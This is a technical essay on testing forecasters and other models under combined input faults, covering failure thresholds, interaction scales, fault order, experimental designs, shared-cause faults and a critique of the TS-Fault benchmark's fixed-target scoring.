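A and B both have an average degradation ratio of 3 over the sweep, and they have the same error at full intensity. A gets steadily worse, while B is almost unaffected by a gap of 67 hours but fails at some point before 101 hours. B is clearly the better choice if the utility repairs every outage within two days, but it is dangerous if outages sometimes last four days, because its good results with shorter gaps give no warning of the failure.

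### Reporting where the error crosses a limit

A failure threshold makes this difference visible. The tester states the largest acceptable error $L$ and reports the lowest intensity at which the error exceeds it. If the error is $E_a \leq L$ at level $s_a$ and $E_b > L$ at the next level $s_b$, a straight line between them gives the estimate

$$s^* = s_a + \frac{L - E_a}{E_b - E_a}\,(s_b - s_a).$$

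With a limit of 5, forecaster A crosses at an intensity of 0.7, or a gap of about 117 hours. For B the formula gives 0.545, or about 91 hours. A limit of 3 reverses the order, with A crossing at about 50 hours and B at about 76. The tester therefore has to base the limit on the utility's needs, such as the cost of reserve power or the error of its fallback forecast, and should set it before seeing the curves.

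The estimate for B is less precise than it looks, because the error may not rise in a straight line between the two levels. The sweep supports only a range of 67 to 101 hours, which a few extra runs within that range would narrow. If a model never crosses the limit, the report should give the longest gap tested, for example "not reached at 168 hours". If the error crosses the limit and later falls back below it, the report should give the first crossing and show the whole curve.

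A limit on the error is better than a limit on the degradation ratio, because a ratio limit is stricter for forecasters with a low clean error.

The average error can be below the limit even when many forecasts are bad. Suppose the limit is 5 and, with a 12-hour gap, 90% of forecasts have an error of 2 and the rest have an error of 20. The average is 3.8, which passes, although one forecast in ten has an error four times the limit. For a utility that has to avoid large individual errors, a more useful threshold is the gap length at which more than, say, 5% of forecasts exceed the limit.

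## How should the faults be combined?

A tester can measure the interaction between faults only by applying them together. The size of the interaction depends on whether the tester expects the separate effects to add or to multiply.

### One example on two scales

Suppose the tester runs the load forecaster under all eight combinations of missing data (M), perturbation (P) and drift (D), each at one fixed intensity. These are invented mean squared errors:

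| Faults present | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| M | 14 |
| P | 13 |
| D | 15 |
| M and P | 17 |
| M and D | 27 |
| P and D | 18 |
| All three | 32 |

On the additive scale, a fault's effect is the error it adds to the clean error, so the effects are 4 for M, 3 for P and 5 for D. With $Y$ for the error and $Y_0$ for the clean error, the interaction of M and D is

$$I_{MD} = Y_{MD} - Y_M - Y_D + Y_0 = 27 - 14 - 15 + 10 = 8.$$

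The same formula gives 17 − 14 − 13 + 10 = 0 for M and P, and 18 − 13 − 15 + 10 = 0 for P and D.

The 8 is also the difference between the increases in error that missing data cause before the drift (4, from 10 to 14) and after it (12, from 15 to 27). This calculation still works for distribution drift, where the runs before and after the change use different days, because each increase compares runs on the same days.

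For all three faults, the separate effects predict 10 + 4 + 3 + 5 = 22. Adding the pair interaction of 8 gives 30. The observed error is 32, so the triple interaction is 2:

$$I_{MPD} = Y_{MPD} - Y_{MP} - Y_{MD} - Y_{PD} + Y_M + Y_P + Y_D - Y_0 = 2.$$

Without the pair runs, the tester would see an excess of 10 but wouldn't know that most of it comes from M and D.

On the multiplicative scale, the effects are the degradation ratios, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.5. Their product is 2.73, so the predicted error with all three faults together is 27.3.

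| Faults present | Predicted by adding | Predicted by multiplying | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| M and P | 17 | 18.2 | 17 |
| M and D | 19 | 21 | 27 |
| P and D | 18 | 19.5 | 18 |
| All three | 22 | 27.3 | 32 |

M and D together produce a larger error than expected on either scale. The other two pairs have no interaction on the additive scale, but their errors are 7% and 8% lower than expected on the multiplicative scale. If M and P together had produced an error of 17.6, the result would have been worse than expected on the additive scale and better than expected on the multiplicative scale. Anyone reporting an interaction therefore has to state which scale they used.

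Addition suits mean squared error fairly well. If two faults shift the forecasts by independent random amounts that average zero, their contributions to the squared error add up exactly. This fails when both faults shift every forecast in the same direction. Suppose the clean misses average zero, missing data lower every forecast by 2 megawatts, and drift lowers every forecast by 2.24. Separately, the faults add 4 and 5 to the squared error. Together they lower the forecasts by 4.24 and add 18, twice the sum of their separate effects. If the drift raised the forecasts by 2.24 instead, the two faults would nearly cancel. A linear forecaster can produce either result, so a large interaction does not prove that the model behaves in a complicated way. Recording the average signed miss as well as the squared error helps to identify these cases.

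For accuracy, multiplying the effects of faults usually makes more sense than adding them. If each of two faults alone lowers accuracy from 90% to 40%, adding the losses gives a predicted accuracy of −10%, while multiplying the fractions of accuracy that remain gives about 18%.

Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects, because a pair interaction combines four error measurements and a triple combines eight. If each measurement had an independent standard error of 1, the standard error would be 2 for a pair and 2.8 for a triple, so a triple interaction of 2 could easily be noise. Reusing the same test cases and random draws, as in an intensity sweep, removes much of this noise.

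### Measured interactions differ between models

*Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation on LLM Performance* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of design on four language models. Each model received the original prompts, prompts that software had rewritten to imitate the grammar of a learner of English, prompts with typing errors, and prompts with both changes. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the rewriting rules based on Arabic and the highest rate of typing errors. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

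| Model | Original | Rewritten | Typing errors | Both | Predicted by adding | Predicted by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8% | 71.7% | 91.0% | 64.6% | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 54.5% | 58.1% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 41.2% |

Llama's combined result falls between the two predictions, so whether the two changes made each other worse depends on the scale. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than both predictions.

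Over the whole GSM8K experiment, the losses were close to additive on average. On MT-Bench, where an AI judge scores conversations from 0 to 5, the average was also close to additive, but it concealed opposite results. The combined loss was 0.12 points smaller than the sum for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.15 points larger for DeepSeek-V3.2. (Liu and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their positive scores mean less damage than expected.)

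Combining changes can also make test cases invalid. Human raters checked 96 prompts that had both the rewriting and the highest rate of typing errors, and judged that only 68 kept their original meaning and key information. Some of the measured loss therefore probably comes from questions that no model could answer correctly. Before scoring a combination, a tester should check that the original answer still applies.

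Robot control provides a more extreme case. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) covers models that move a robot according to camera images and written instructions. For one of them, OpenVLA, an altered camera view alone raised the estimated risk of failure by 0.82 compared with clean images, altered lighting alone raised it by 0.67, and the two together raised it by 0.86. On the additive scale that is an interaction of −0.63, because either fault is nearly enough to make the robot fail. When both faults were present, restoring only the view lowered the risk by 0.19, and restoring only the lighting lowered it by 0.04. An engineer who fixed only the lighting might therefore wrongly conclude that lighting didn't matter. For a second model, π0.5, the effects were mostly additive.

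When single faults are already severe, their joint loss may often be smaller than the sum of their separate losses. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested models that take several kinds of input at once. For all four types of combination it compared in detail, the joint loss was smaller than the sum, by between 0.9 and 22.6 percentage points on average. The strongest single corruption accounted for most of the joint loss.

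These results don't support adding or multiplying the effects of separate faults as a general rule. The interaction between faults has to be measured for each model, and the interaction measured on OpenVLA would have been a poor predictor even for another robot controller on similar tasks.

### The order of the faults

Suppose the load meter's noise has a standard deviation of 5 megawatts, and a six-hour gap follows one noisy reading. The cleaning code again fills gaps with the last value.

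If the tester adds the noise and then deletes the six readings, the code copies one noisy value into the gap. All seven hours then share the same error, so the error in their average has a standard deviation of 5. If the tester deletes the readings, fills the gap and then adds noise, the seven hours get independent errors. These partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the error in the average falls to $5/\sqrt{7}$, or about 1.9. A forecaster that averages its inputs would look more robust in the second test.

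The second order is also unrealistic because it adds measurement noise to six values that no meter measured and inserts a fault after the predictor's own cleaning step.

Adding noise and deleting values give the same result in either order only if missing values stay missing and the deletion rule doesn't depend on the readings. A meter that overheats under heavy load should lose readings based on the true load, whereas a data check that discards anything above 70 megawatts should use the noisy reading. The test code should therefore keep a copy of the true values alongside the damaged ones.

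Unit errors make the order matter even more. If a load of 50 megawatts picks up 2 megawatts of noise before the software switches to kilowatts, the recorded value is 52,000. Adding the 2 after the switch gives 50,002, which makes the noise negligible.

A sensible default is to follow the data from the world to storage:

| Stage | Typical faults | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| World | New consumption patterns | Select or simulate the new loads and their outcomes |
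| Sensor | Wrong gain, offset, noise, freezing | Apply the gain and offset to the true load, add noise, then freeze the result |
| Transmission | Gaps and delays | Delete or delay the readings that the sensor produced |
| Storage | Wrong units, missing values saved as zero | Alter whatever arrived |

The predictor then cleans the data, fills in missing values and scales the inputs itself, as usual. Real systems may differ from this default. For example, some meters convert units internally before transmitting, and the test should then do the same.

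In images, too, changing the order of the faults can change the physical event they represent. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (Mason, Sasaki and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of shrinking and blurring a photograph. Shrinking it and then blurring it imitates a distant object seen with blurred vision, while blurring it and then shrinking it imitates an object that is itself blurry, perhaps because its edges are damaged.

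Testing every order takes many runs. For three faults with six levels each, *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) counts 216 combinations if order doesn't matter and 916 if it does. Testing only the orders that could occur in the system takes fewer runs. If the real order is unknown, the tester can run one important combination in both orders and report the difference.

### How many combinations to run

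The 216 combinations come from multiplying six levels, including zero, for each of three faults. Smaller designs leave out different things:

| Design | Fault conditions | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fault on or off, at one level | 8 | All interactions at that level | Everything at other levels |
| One fault at a time | 16 | The error curve of each fault | All interactions |
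| Covering array for pairs | 36 | The error in at least one run with every pair of levels | Most triples, and which fault caused a high error |
| All single faults and pairs | 91 | All pair interactions | Triple interactions |
| Full grid | 216 | All interactions at the chosen levels | Failures between or beyond those levels |

Statisticians call the eight-run design in the worked example a two-level factorial design. It takes few runs for three faults, but the number doubles with each additional fault and reaches 256 for eight.

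A fractional factorial design runs only a chosen part of the set. For instance, the tester might run just M, P, D and all three together, and estimate the effect of P as the average error with it minus the average error without it:

$$\frac{13 + 32}{2} - \frac{14 + 15}{2} = 8.$$

In the full set of eight runs, the same calculation gives an average effect of only 3.5. The other 4.5 comes from the interaction of M and D, which the four runs cannot separate from the effect of P. An engineer who relied on the four runs would waste money on noise filters. Fractional designs are useful for finding out which of many faults matter at all, but only if the interactions they mix with the effects of single faults are probably small.

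A covering array for pairs, a method from software testing, is a set of runs that includes every pair of levels of any two faults at least once. If M, D and P each have levels 0 to 5, the tester can run all 36 combinations of M and D and set P to the remainder when M + D is divided by 6. For example, when M is 4 and D is 5, P is 3. No smaller set would work, because any two faults have 36 pairs of levels and each run covers only one of them.

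According to Arif and colleagues, the method assumes that most failures come from interactions among only a few parameters. This assumption suits software that either crashes or doesn't. If a program always crashes when one setting is 4 and another is 5, one run with that pair will reveal the bug, whatever the value of a third setting.

The array has a serious gap when used to test a forecaster, whose error usually rises gradually. Of the 36 runs, one is clean, 15 have two faults and 20 have three. None has a single fault, so the tester cannot compute any interaction from the array alone. Adding the 15 single-fault runs gives an interaction for only 15 of the 75 two-fault combinations. The array also includes just 20 of the 125 combinations with all three faults, and it omits the one with all three at their maximum, which is worth adding by hand.

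### Predicting the combinations that nobody ran

Arif and colleagues try to avoid most three-fault runs by predicting their results. If perturbations act independently, they expect accuracy under several at once to be the product of the accuracies under each one alone. For example, accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% would give 72% under the first two and 50.4% under all three. They propose running the pairs to check this rule and using it for triples where it holds.

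As written, the rule counts the model's mistakes on clean inputs more than once. One of the paper's own test models, an object detector, scores 82.2% on clean images. If two perturbations did no harm, the model would still score 82.2% under each, but the rule would predict 67.6% (0.822 × 0.822) under both together. Dividing each accuracy by the clean accuracy before multiplying corrects this.

When perturbations don't act independently, Arif and colleagues train a second model on the results of runs with one or two perturbations and use it to predict accuracy for the other combinations. They tested this on four image tasks and one language task, with three perturbations at six levels. More than 90% of the predicted accuracies were within 10 percentage points of the measured ones, though that share includes the runs used for training. For a group of 27 harsh combinations left out of training,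 the error in the predicted average was at most 10.9 points. Training on single and paired perturbations also worked better than training on the same number of combinations chosen at random.

Even exact results for every pair of faults can miss an interaction among three. Suppose the cleaning code takes the median of five thermometers, and each fault makes a different thermometer read 20 degrees high. The median stays close to the true temperature with one or two faults but jumps by about 20 degrees with three. All the single and paired runs would look harmless, so any prediction based on them would miss the failure. Systems with backup sensors or voting therefore need some runs with more faults than they are designed to tolerate.

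Newer work by the same group shows how often severe failures need several perturbations. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) ran all 1,296 combinations of four perturbations, each at six levels, on image, text and code tasks. They looked for combinations that do great harm while leaving the input close to the original, and kept those that no other combination beat on both counts. For images, they measured closeness with SSIM and with KID, which compares the whole set of damaged images with the whole set of clean ones.

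| Perturbations applied together | Combinations | Kept using SSIM | Kept using KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 150 | 12 | 7 |
| 3 | 500 | 4 | 14 |
| 4 | 625 | 2 | 2 |

Testing only single perturbations would have missed most of the combinations kept under either measure of closeness. But a randomly chosen single perturbation was far more likely to be kept than a randomly chosen set of four, so it makes sense to start with singles and pairs. The study's guided search found all the kept combinations after trying 36% to 89% of the 1,296 possible ones, depending on the task and the measure, so at the upper end it saves little over running them all.

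For three faults, a reasonable plan is to run each fault alone at every level (16 conditions, including the clean one), then run the three pairs and all three faults together at a moderate and a high level (8 more). If one pair has a large interaction, as M and D do in the example, the tester can run the other 23 combinations of that pair's levels. That makes 47 conditions instead of the 216 in a full grid. The plan could still miss an interaction in one of the other pairs, such as one between a very mild drift and a very long gap.

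A full grid is practical when each factor has only two or three levels. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) tested agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, and varied repetition, task wording and the rate of tool failures together. The two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old, and each configuration had only two trials. Gemini's success rate was 96.9% with the original wording, 88.1% with heavier rewording and 84.0% with rewording and tool failures together. In a separate experiment, the success rate was higher with a mixture of tool failures (96.25%) than with rate limits alone (93.75%). The test injected at most one failure per tool call, so the mixture replaced some rate limits with easier failures, such as timeouts. This is a simpler explanation than Gupta's suggestion that variety may help agents adapt. It also fits the average success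 rate for the three kinds of failure that Gupta tested separately, which was 96.7%, close to the result for the mixture. Mixing faults at a fixed total rate is a different test from injecting them together.

### Faults with a shared cause

The designs above treat every combination as equally interesting, but in service some combinations are much more common than others. Suppose missing data and drift are each present 10% of the time and the errors are those in the worked example. If the two faults occur independently, they coincide 1% of the time and the average error is

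$$0.81 \times 10 + 0.09 \times 14 + 0.09 \times 15 + 0.01 \times 27 = 10.98.$$

If a single cause always produces both faults, the average error is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 27 = 11.7. The extra error over a clean system rises from 0.98 to 1.7, although neither fault has become more frequent. The whole difference comes from the interaction. Without it, the error for M and D together would be 19, and the average would be 10.9 in both cases.

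To simulate a shared cause, the tester draws the cause first and then the faults. For example, a storm might occur in 2% of hours, and each meter's radio link might fail with probability 0.3 during a storm and 0.01 otherwise. Links then tend to fail together, even though the tester never directly specifies that they should. TS-Fault, the forecasting benchmark described earlier, includes a coupled fault in which a change in the load pattern and missing data occur together.

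SAVAGE, the 2025 system that searches for damaging data errors, represents such dependencies more generally. Zhu and colleagues draw a graph with a node for each original column, a node for its damaged version and nodes for random noise. An arrow means that the chance or size of an error in one column depends on the value of another. An optional node controls whether a record enters the dataset. In one example, a loan's repayment record goes missing with 95% probability if the applicant belongs to a minority and the outcome has a particular value, and never otherwise. In another, police patrols determine which crimes enter the records, and some of the recorded outcomes are wrong.

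The search has two levels. The upper level chooses which columns determine where the errors occur, starting with single columns. For each choice, the lower level tunes the ranges of values and the error probability, and reruns the process from cleaning to training to measure how far the score falls. The system keeps the most damaging choices, adds a column to each and repeats until the score stops falling. The user can cap the share of damaged records and exclude patterns that seem implausible.

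Damaging patterns are rare, so random tests tend to miss them. In one dataset of employees, Zhu and colleagues tuned the errors for all 5,619 possible graphs with missing values in one column. Only 16 lowered AUC by 0.24 or more, and a random sample of 100 graphs would have had about a one-in-four chance of including any of them. On census data with mean filling and a cap of 50%, the most damaging of 100 random graphs left AUC at 0.80, while the guided search lowered it to 0.39.

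They also compared SAVAGE with the hand-written rules for missing values in Shades-of-Null, using that benchmark's diabetes data. F1 on clean data was 0.95.

| Error budget | F1, hand-written rules | F1, SAVAGE |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.36 |

SAVAGE's pattern hid values for people with diabetes who had no family history of it and had been pregnant at most twice. The hand-written rules did not use the diagnosis to decide which values to hide.

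Unlike most fault tests, these experiments corrupt only the training data unless Zhu and colleagues say otherwise, so the model learns a false relation and is then tested on clean records. In the diabetes comparison, the test data also had values missing completely at random. The results therefore show how much structured errors can mislead training, but not how much the same errors would harm a model trained on clean data. The graph can describe several linked faults, but the search covers only one type of error in one column at a time, so the experiments did not look for the worst combination of faults.

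The earlier finding that gaps in census tables are mostly systematic comes from the same paper. Zhu and colleagues examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns and tried to predict which values were missing from the other columns. F1 was above 0.9 for 91% of the incomplete columns. That is a strong result, but F1 can also be high simply because most of a column is missing. If 95% of the values are missing, always guessing "missing" gives an F1 of 0.97. The share of columns with systematic gaps may be somewhat lower than 91%. A utility can run a similar check on its own logs by testing whether weather, load or gaps in other channels predict each gap better than a constant guess.

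### Training on single faults

Predictors are often made more robust by adding simulated faults to their training data. Testing such a predictor on one fault at a time can be misleading, as an experiment by Mason and colleagues shows. They trained classifiers on images of handwritten characters, everyday objects and faces. The images were either clean or had one of six corruptions: lower contrast, blur, random pixels, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation or a swirl. They then tested the classifiers on 160 combinations of these corruptions that had not appeared in training.

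| Corruptions in the image | Ordered combinations tested | Ordered combinations possible | Accuracy with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | Close to that of a model trained and tested on clean images |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | Far above chance, but always below the clean level |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | Lower, but still fairly good |
| 4 | 30 | 360 | Lower again |
| 5 | 30 | 720 | Rarely above chance |
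| 6 | 30 | 720 | Rarely above chance |

Some decline is inevitable, since each corruption kept its full strength and an image with six of them is hard for anyone to recognise. But accuracy fell much more steeply than it would have if the effects were independent. If each corruption alone left 95% of the clean accuracy, six independent ones would leave about 74%. Accuracy stayed below the clean level even for pairs of reversible changes, such as inverting the colours and rotating the image, which destroy no information.

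Mason and colleagues also tried two other methods. One trained the network to represent an image the same way whatever its corruption, which helped only slightly. The other added a separate module to undo each corruption. This method had the highest average accuracy in almost every group, but someone has to specify which corruptions are present, and the results varied considerably when they repeated the training with different random seeds.

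The single-corruption test used the same six corruptions as training, so the near-perfect scores on it are little evidence of performance on combinations. A utility that trains its forecaster on simulated gaps and noise should reserve some combinations for testing only.

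## What happened when a regime change and missing data were injected together?

TS-Fault, the forecasting benchmark that Zhao and colleagues released in June 2026, includes a fault that imitates the earlier example of a power grid emergency, in which the load pattern changes and readings go missing at the same time. The forecaster's error rose at least tenfold in 86% of the results for this fault. But the benchmark compares every forecast with the values that would have followed without the change, so some of the increase may come from models that followed the change correctly.

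### The four fault modes

Zhao and colleagues sort faults in two ways. Observation-level faults damage only the readings, usually for a short time, while mechanism-level faults change the process behind the readings, usually for good. Both types can act on single channels or on the relations between channels, which gives four modes:

| Fault mode | Level | Acts on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | Observation | Single channels | A meter spikes briefly, and a buffer then shifts or stretches the spike in time |
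| Dependency fracture | Observation | Relations between channels | Two substations that normally rise together respond hours apart, or in opposite directions |
| Regime change with gaps | Mechanism | Single channels | The load pattern changes, and readings go missing around the change |
| Cascade | Mechanism | Relations between channels | A faulty sensor's error spreads to other channels |

The cascade starts in the channels whose past readings most improve predictions of other channels. The operator adds a sensor fault to these channels, such as a growing offset or a frozen value. It passes the error on to dependent channels with a delay and gradual decay, then deletes readings from those dependent channels, more often where the passed-on error is large.

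The regime change takes four steps.

1. Split the readings into a slow trend $T_t$, a repeating seasonal pattern $S_t$ and a residual $R_t$. Choose a switch point $\tau$ near the end of the input, preferably where the slope, cycle or volatility already changes.
2. Rewrite all three parts from $\tau$ onwards:

$$\tilde{T}_t = T_t + \Delta_\beta(t-\tau) + \Delta_b, \qquad \tilde{S}_t = a_s S_{\phi_s(t)}, \qquad \tilde{R}_t = c_r R_t.$$

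   Here $\Delta_\beta$ and $\Delta_b$ change the slope and level, $a_s$ changes the size of the seasonal swings, $\phi_s$ changes their timing, and $c_r$ changes the amount of noise. The sum of the three parts is the new regime, $\bar{z}_t$.
3. Blend the old readings $x_t$ with the new regime, using a weight $\omega_t$ that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around the switch:

$$z_t = (1-\omega_t)\,x_t + \omega_t\,\bar{z}_t.$$

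4. Delete blocks of readings and put a substitute value in each gap. The chance that a gap starts rises with $h_t = 4\omega_t(1-\omega_t)$, which peaks in the middle of the switch. It also depends on volatility, on how unusual the reading is and on how fragile the channel is. Each gap lasts a random number of steps.

In the invented example below, a flat load of 50 megawatts rises by 10 megawatts and then climbs by 1 megawatt an hour. The chance of a gap depends only on $h_t$.

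| Hours after the switch | Old load | New regime | Weight $\omega_t$ | Blended load | Chance that a gap starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 | 0.50 | 55.0 | 27% |
| 2 | 50 | 62 | 0.73 | 58.8 | 16% |
| 4 | 50 | 64 | 0.88 | 62.3 | 6% |
| 6 | 50 | 66 | 0.95 | 65.2 | 3% |
| 8 | 50 | 68 | 0.98 | 67.7 | 2% |

### Putting the fault where it matters

A fault in a quiet stretch two weeks ago may hardly affect the forecast. Zhao and colleagues therefore score many candidate windows within the input and choose at random among the highest-scoring ones. The score is a weighted sum of four parts:

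- Change: fit a simple predictor to each half of the window and measure how badly each one predicts the other half. A large error suggests that the pattern changes in the middle.
- Cycle: measure how close the window's centre is to a peak or trough of the main cycle.
- Volatility: measure how much the readings vary within the window.
- Influence: hide the window from a reference forecaster and measure how far its forecast moves.

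The weights differ between modes, and the first part counts for more in the regime change. Placing faults this way makes the test harsher than placing them at random times, so its results overstate the average damage from a fault that could occur at any hour. Zhao and colleagues report no runs with random placement, so they don't show by how much. The fourth part also depends on the reference forecaster, and a model that relies on the same stretches as that forecaster may degrade more than one that doesn't.

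### The results by mode

The study tests 21 forecasters, from simple rules to large pretrained models, on six datasets of electricity-transformer, load and weather readings. Combining the six datasets with four modes and five difficulty levels gives the 120 configurations, each with 20 pairs of inputs.

Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by error on clean inputs and again by error on faulted inputs. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

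| Fault mode | Median increase in error | Rank correlation, clean and faulted | Error increases of tenfold or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | 3.7% | 0.925 | 0 |
| Dependency fracture | 0.1% | 0.952 | 0 |
| Regime change with gaps | About 18,000% | 0.032 | 537 |
| Cascade | About 1,400% | 0.055 | 347 |

All 884 tenfold increases are in the two mechanism-level modes. Zhao and colleagues conclude that clean error is a sound basis for choosing a model when faults affect only the readings, but is almost useless when they affect the mechanism. (Their overall ranking of the models by robustness also depends on how they average the results.)

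The first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a fault that raises the error by only 0.1% can hardly change the order of the models. SensorFault-Bench, described earlier, used stronger and longer-lasting observation faults. On three of its four datasets, the most accurate model on clean data was not the most accurate under faults.

The two correlations near zero are also imprecise. With 21 models, a measured correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.4 and 0.45. Without the three pretrained models, the two correlations were 0.21 and 0.19.

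The Naive model repeats the last reading, so its errors indicate how large the faults were. Its mean squared error was 1.24 on clean data and averaged 129.5 over the four modes, almost all of it from the regime change and the cascade. For the error to be that large, those two modes must have moved the last reading by at least 15 units (root mean square). The same calculation gives about 4 units at the mildest level and 23 at the harshest. The clean errors suggest that these units are standard deviations. For a load with a mean of 50 megawatts and a standard deviation of 5, a shift of 15 standard deviations would give a reading of 125 megawatts, or −25. An ordinary range check would stop many such readings before they reached the model.

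The Naive model's median error did not change in the two observation-level modes, so the last reading usually stayed intact. Comparing observation-level with mechanism-level faults therefore also means comparing small faults with very large ones.

### Following the change counts as a mistake

TS-Fault keeps the target fixed, so the correct answer still comes from the old regime. The example above shows how this affects the scores. Ten hours after the switch, the load would be 51 megawatts in the old regime and 71 in the new one. One forecaster follows recent readings, and another always predicts its training average of 48 megawatts.

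| Forecaster | Forecast | Squared error if the old regime returns | Squared error if the new regime lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows recent readings | 70 | 361 | 1 |
| Always predicts 48 | 48 | 9 | 529 |

On clean input, the first forecaster predicts 50 and has an error of 1, so TS-Fault would give it a degradation ratio of 361. The second has an error of 9 with or without the fault, so its ratio is a perfect 1. If the change is real and lasts, the first forecaster is almost exactly right and the second is useless.

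Zhao and colleagues keep the target fixed to isolate robustness to damaged inputs. They want to score a model on recovering the true future, "never on predicting the corruption itself". A fixed target is fair if the new regime exists only in the recording, for example because a software fault gradually rescales the readings, and in one place they do call the regime spurious. But they also define the mode as a change in the process that generates the data, and their example is a grid entering emergency operation. The fixed target would then be correct only if the emergency ended just as the forecast began.

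The same objection applies to the cascade, where the error is supposed to change both the true state of other parts of the system and their readings.

A real regime change gave the opposite result. In March 2020, France's lockdown abruptly lowered electricity use and made weekdays resemble Saturdays. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) compared a standard statistical model with versions that kept adjusting to new data. The table gives the average percentage error.

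| Model | September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of the change | Mid-April to early June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed after training | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Adjusts continuously | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Adjusts, with a sudden break allowed at the lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |

Adapting to the change removed up to 43% of the error in the first month. These models updated their coefficients as new loads arrived. TS-Fault tests models without any updating, so the two studies do not measure quite the same ability. But using recent readings also helped a model that was no longer being trained. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes the winning entry in a contest to forecast one area's load after the pandemic had changed it. A small neural network trained on data from before 2020 had 57% less error after a correction based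 on recent forecasting errors.

Image classifiers show a similar conflict between stability and responsiveness. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that defences against small misleading changes made models worse at responding to small changes that altered the correct label.

The fixed target also affects the study's finding about pretrained models. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, which were not trained on the six datasets, had the highest errors under faults, between 153 and 166. Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretraining biases these models strongly toward cyclical, smooth forecasts, which amplifies the error. But the Naive model, which involves no learning, still had an error of 129.5, so staying close to the latest readings is enough to produce most of the pretrained models' error.

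Copying may partly explain the TS-Fault results. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, found that Chronos often forecasts chaotic systems by finding an earlier stretch that resembles the latest readings and repeating what followed. If a model did this after an artificial regime change, the best match would probably lie in the altered stretch, and the model would copy the fault into its forecast. Forecasts from several other pretrained models moved towards the average instead, which should do less harm here. Nobody has checked whether either behaviour explains the TS-Fault results.

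### Are the recurrent networks robust?

Two older designs, LSTM and GRU, were barely affected by the faults. Their degradation ratios were 1.07 and 1.14, while most other models had ratios above 50. Both are recurrent networks, which process the input one step at a time and carry a summary forward. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low ratios to this running summary smoothing the fault away.

Another possibility is that these networks made little use of recent readings in the first place. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, supports this for the electricity-load dataset.

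| Model | Clean error, all datasets | Error with faults, all datasets | Clean error, electricity load |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.775 | 0.62 |
| SeasonalNaive, which repeats an earlier cycle | 0.905 | 118.5 | 0.38 |
| DLinear, a linear model | 0.562 | 66.85 | 0.13 |

On the load data, both networks did much worse than a rule that copies an earlier cycle, and their errors were about five times DLinear's. A model that extracted even the daily pattern from its input should have done better. The two networks' errors under faults also differed by no more than 0.03 on any dataset, as if both defaulted to almost the same forecast once the input became extreme.

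Too little training might be responsible. Every trained model had at most 10 passes through the data, and a recurrent network may need more. Flat forecasts are not unusual for such networks. *Time Series Forecasting Using LSTM Networks* (2020) includes an example in which a plain LSTM gives an almost constant forecast for a spiky series.

But the two networks did not ignore their input completely. A constant forecast would have a ratio of exactly 1, and GRU's median error rose by 26% under the regime change. A third explanation is that the values in a recurrent network's summary always lie between −1 and 1, so an ordinary output layer can produce only a limited range of forecasts, however extreme the input. That limit would be real protection against absurd readings, but an engineer could give a more accurate model the same protection by limiting its forecasts to a plausible range.

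### Forecasters that would settle it

Running a few control forecasters on the same inputs could help separate these explanations. The tester would score each forecast against both the original future and a future in which the new regime continues. The operator's formulas can generate the second future, and scoring each forecast twice needs no extra model runs.

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, provide a useful model, because their correct answers do follow the new regime. They generated sequences from one linear rule up to a switch and from a different rule afterwards, then trained transformers to predict the next value. One of their baselines received the true switch time and fitted only the data from the current regime. Another had to infer the time. It made a prediction $m_k$ for every possible switch point $k$ and weighted each by the probability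 $\alpha_k$ of that switch point given the data:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_k \alpha_k m_k.$$

For TS-Fault, the controls might be:

| Control forecaster | Old regime returns | New regime lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training average for that hour and weekday | Degradation ratio of exactly 1 | High error |
| Uses only readings from before the switch | Low error | High error |
| Uses only readings from after the switch | High error | Low error, if enough readings remain |
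| DLinear with forecasts limited to the training range | Far below DLinear's usual error | Depends on whether the new loads fall inside the range |

If the LSTM's errors resemble those in the first row, its good ratio has little to do with detecting a fault. If it matches the second row, including the low error, it can to some extent ignore the false regime. If limiting DLinear's forecasts removes most of its extra error, much of the gap between the two designs comes from the range of their forecasts.

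A simpler check, without any fault, is to give the LSTM a clean input from another week, starting on the same weekday and hour, and score the forecast against the original target. If the error hardly rises, the LSTM was not using the details specific to the week it received. To see whether the LSTM remains stable when better trained, the tester could retrain it until it matches DLinear on clean data and then repeat the fault test.

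### No runs with one part alone

The study never tests the gaps or the regime change alone, and the harder levels increase both together. Those levels also move the regime change closer to the forecast and tie the gaps more tightly to it. The results therefore cannot show how much damage each one causes or whether the two interact.

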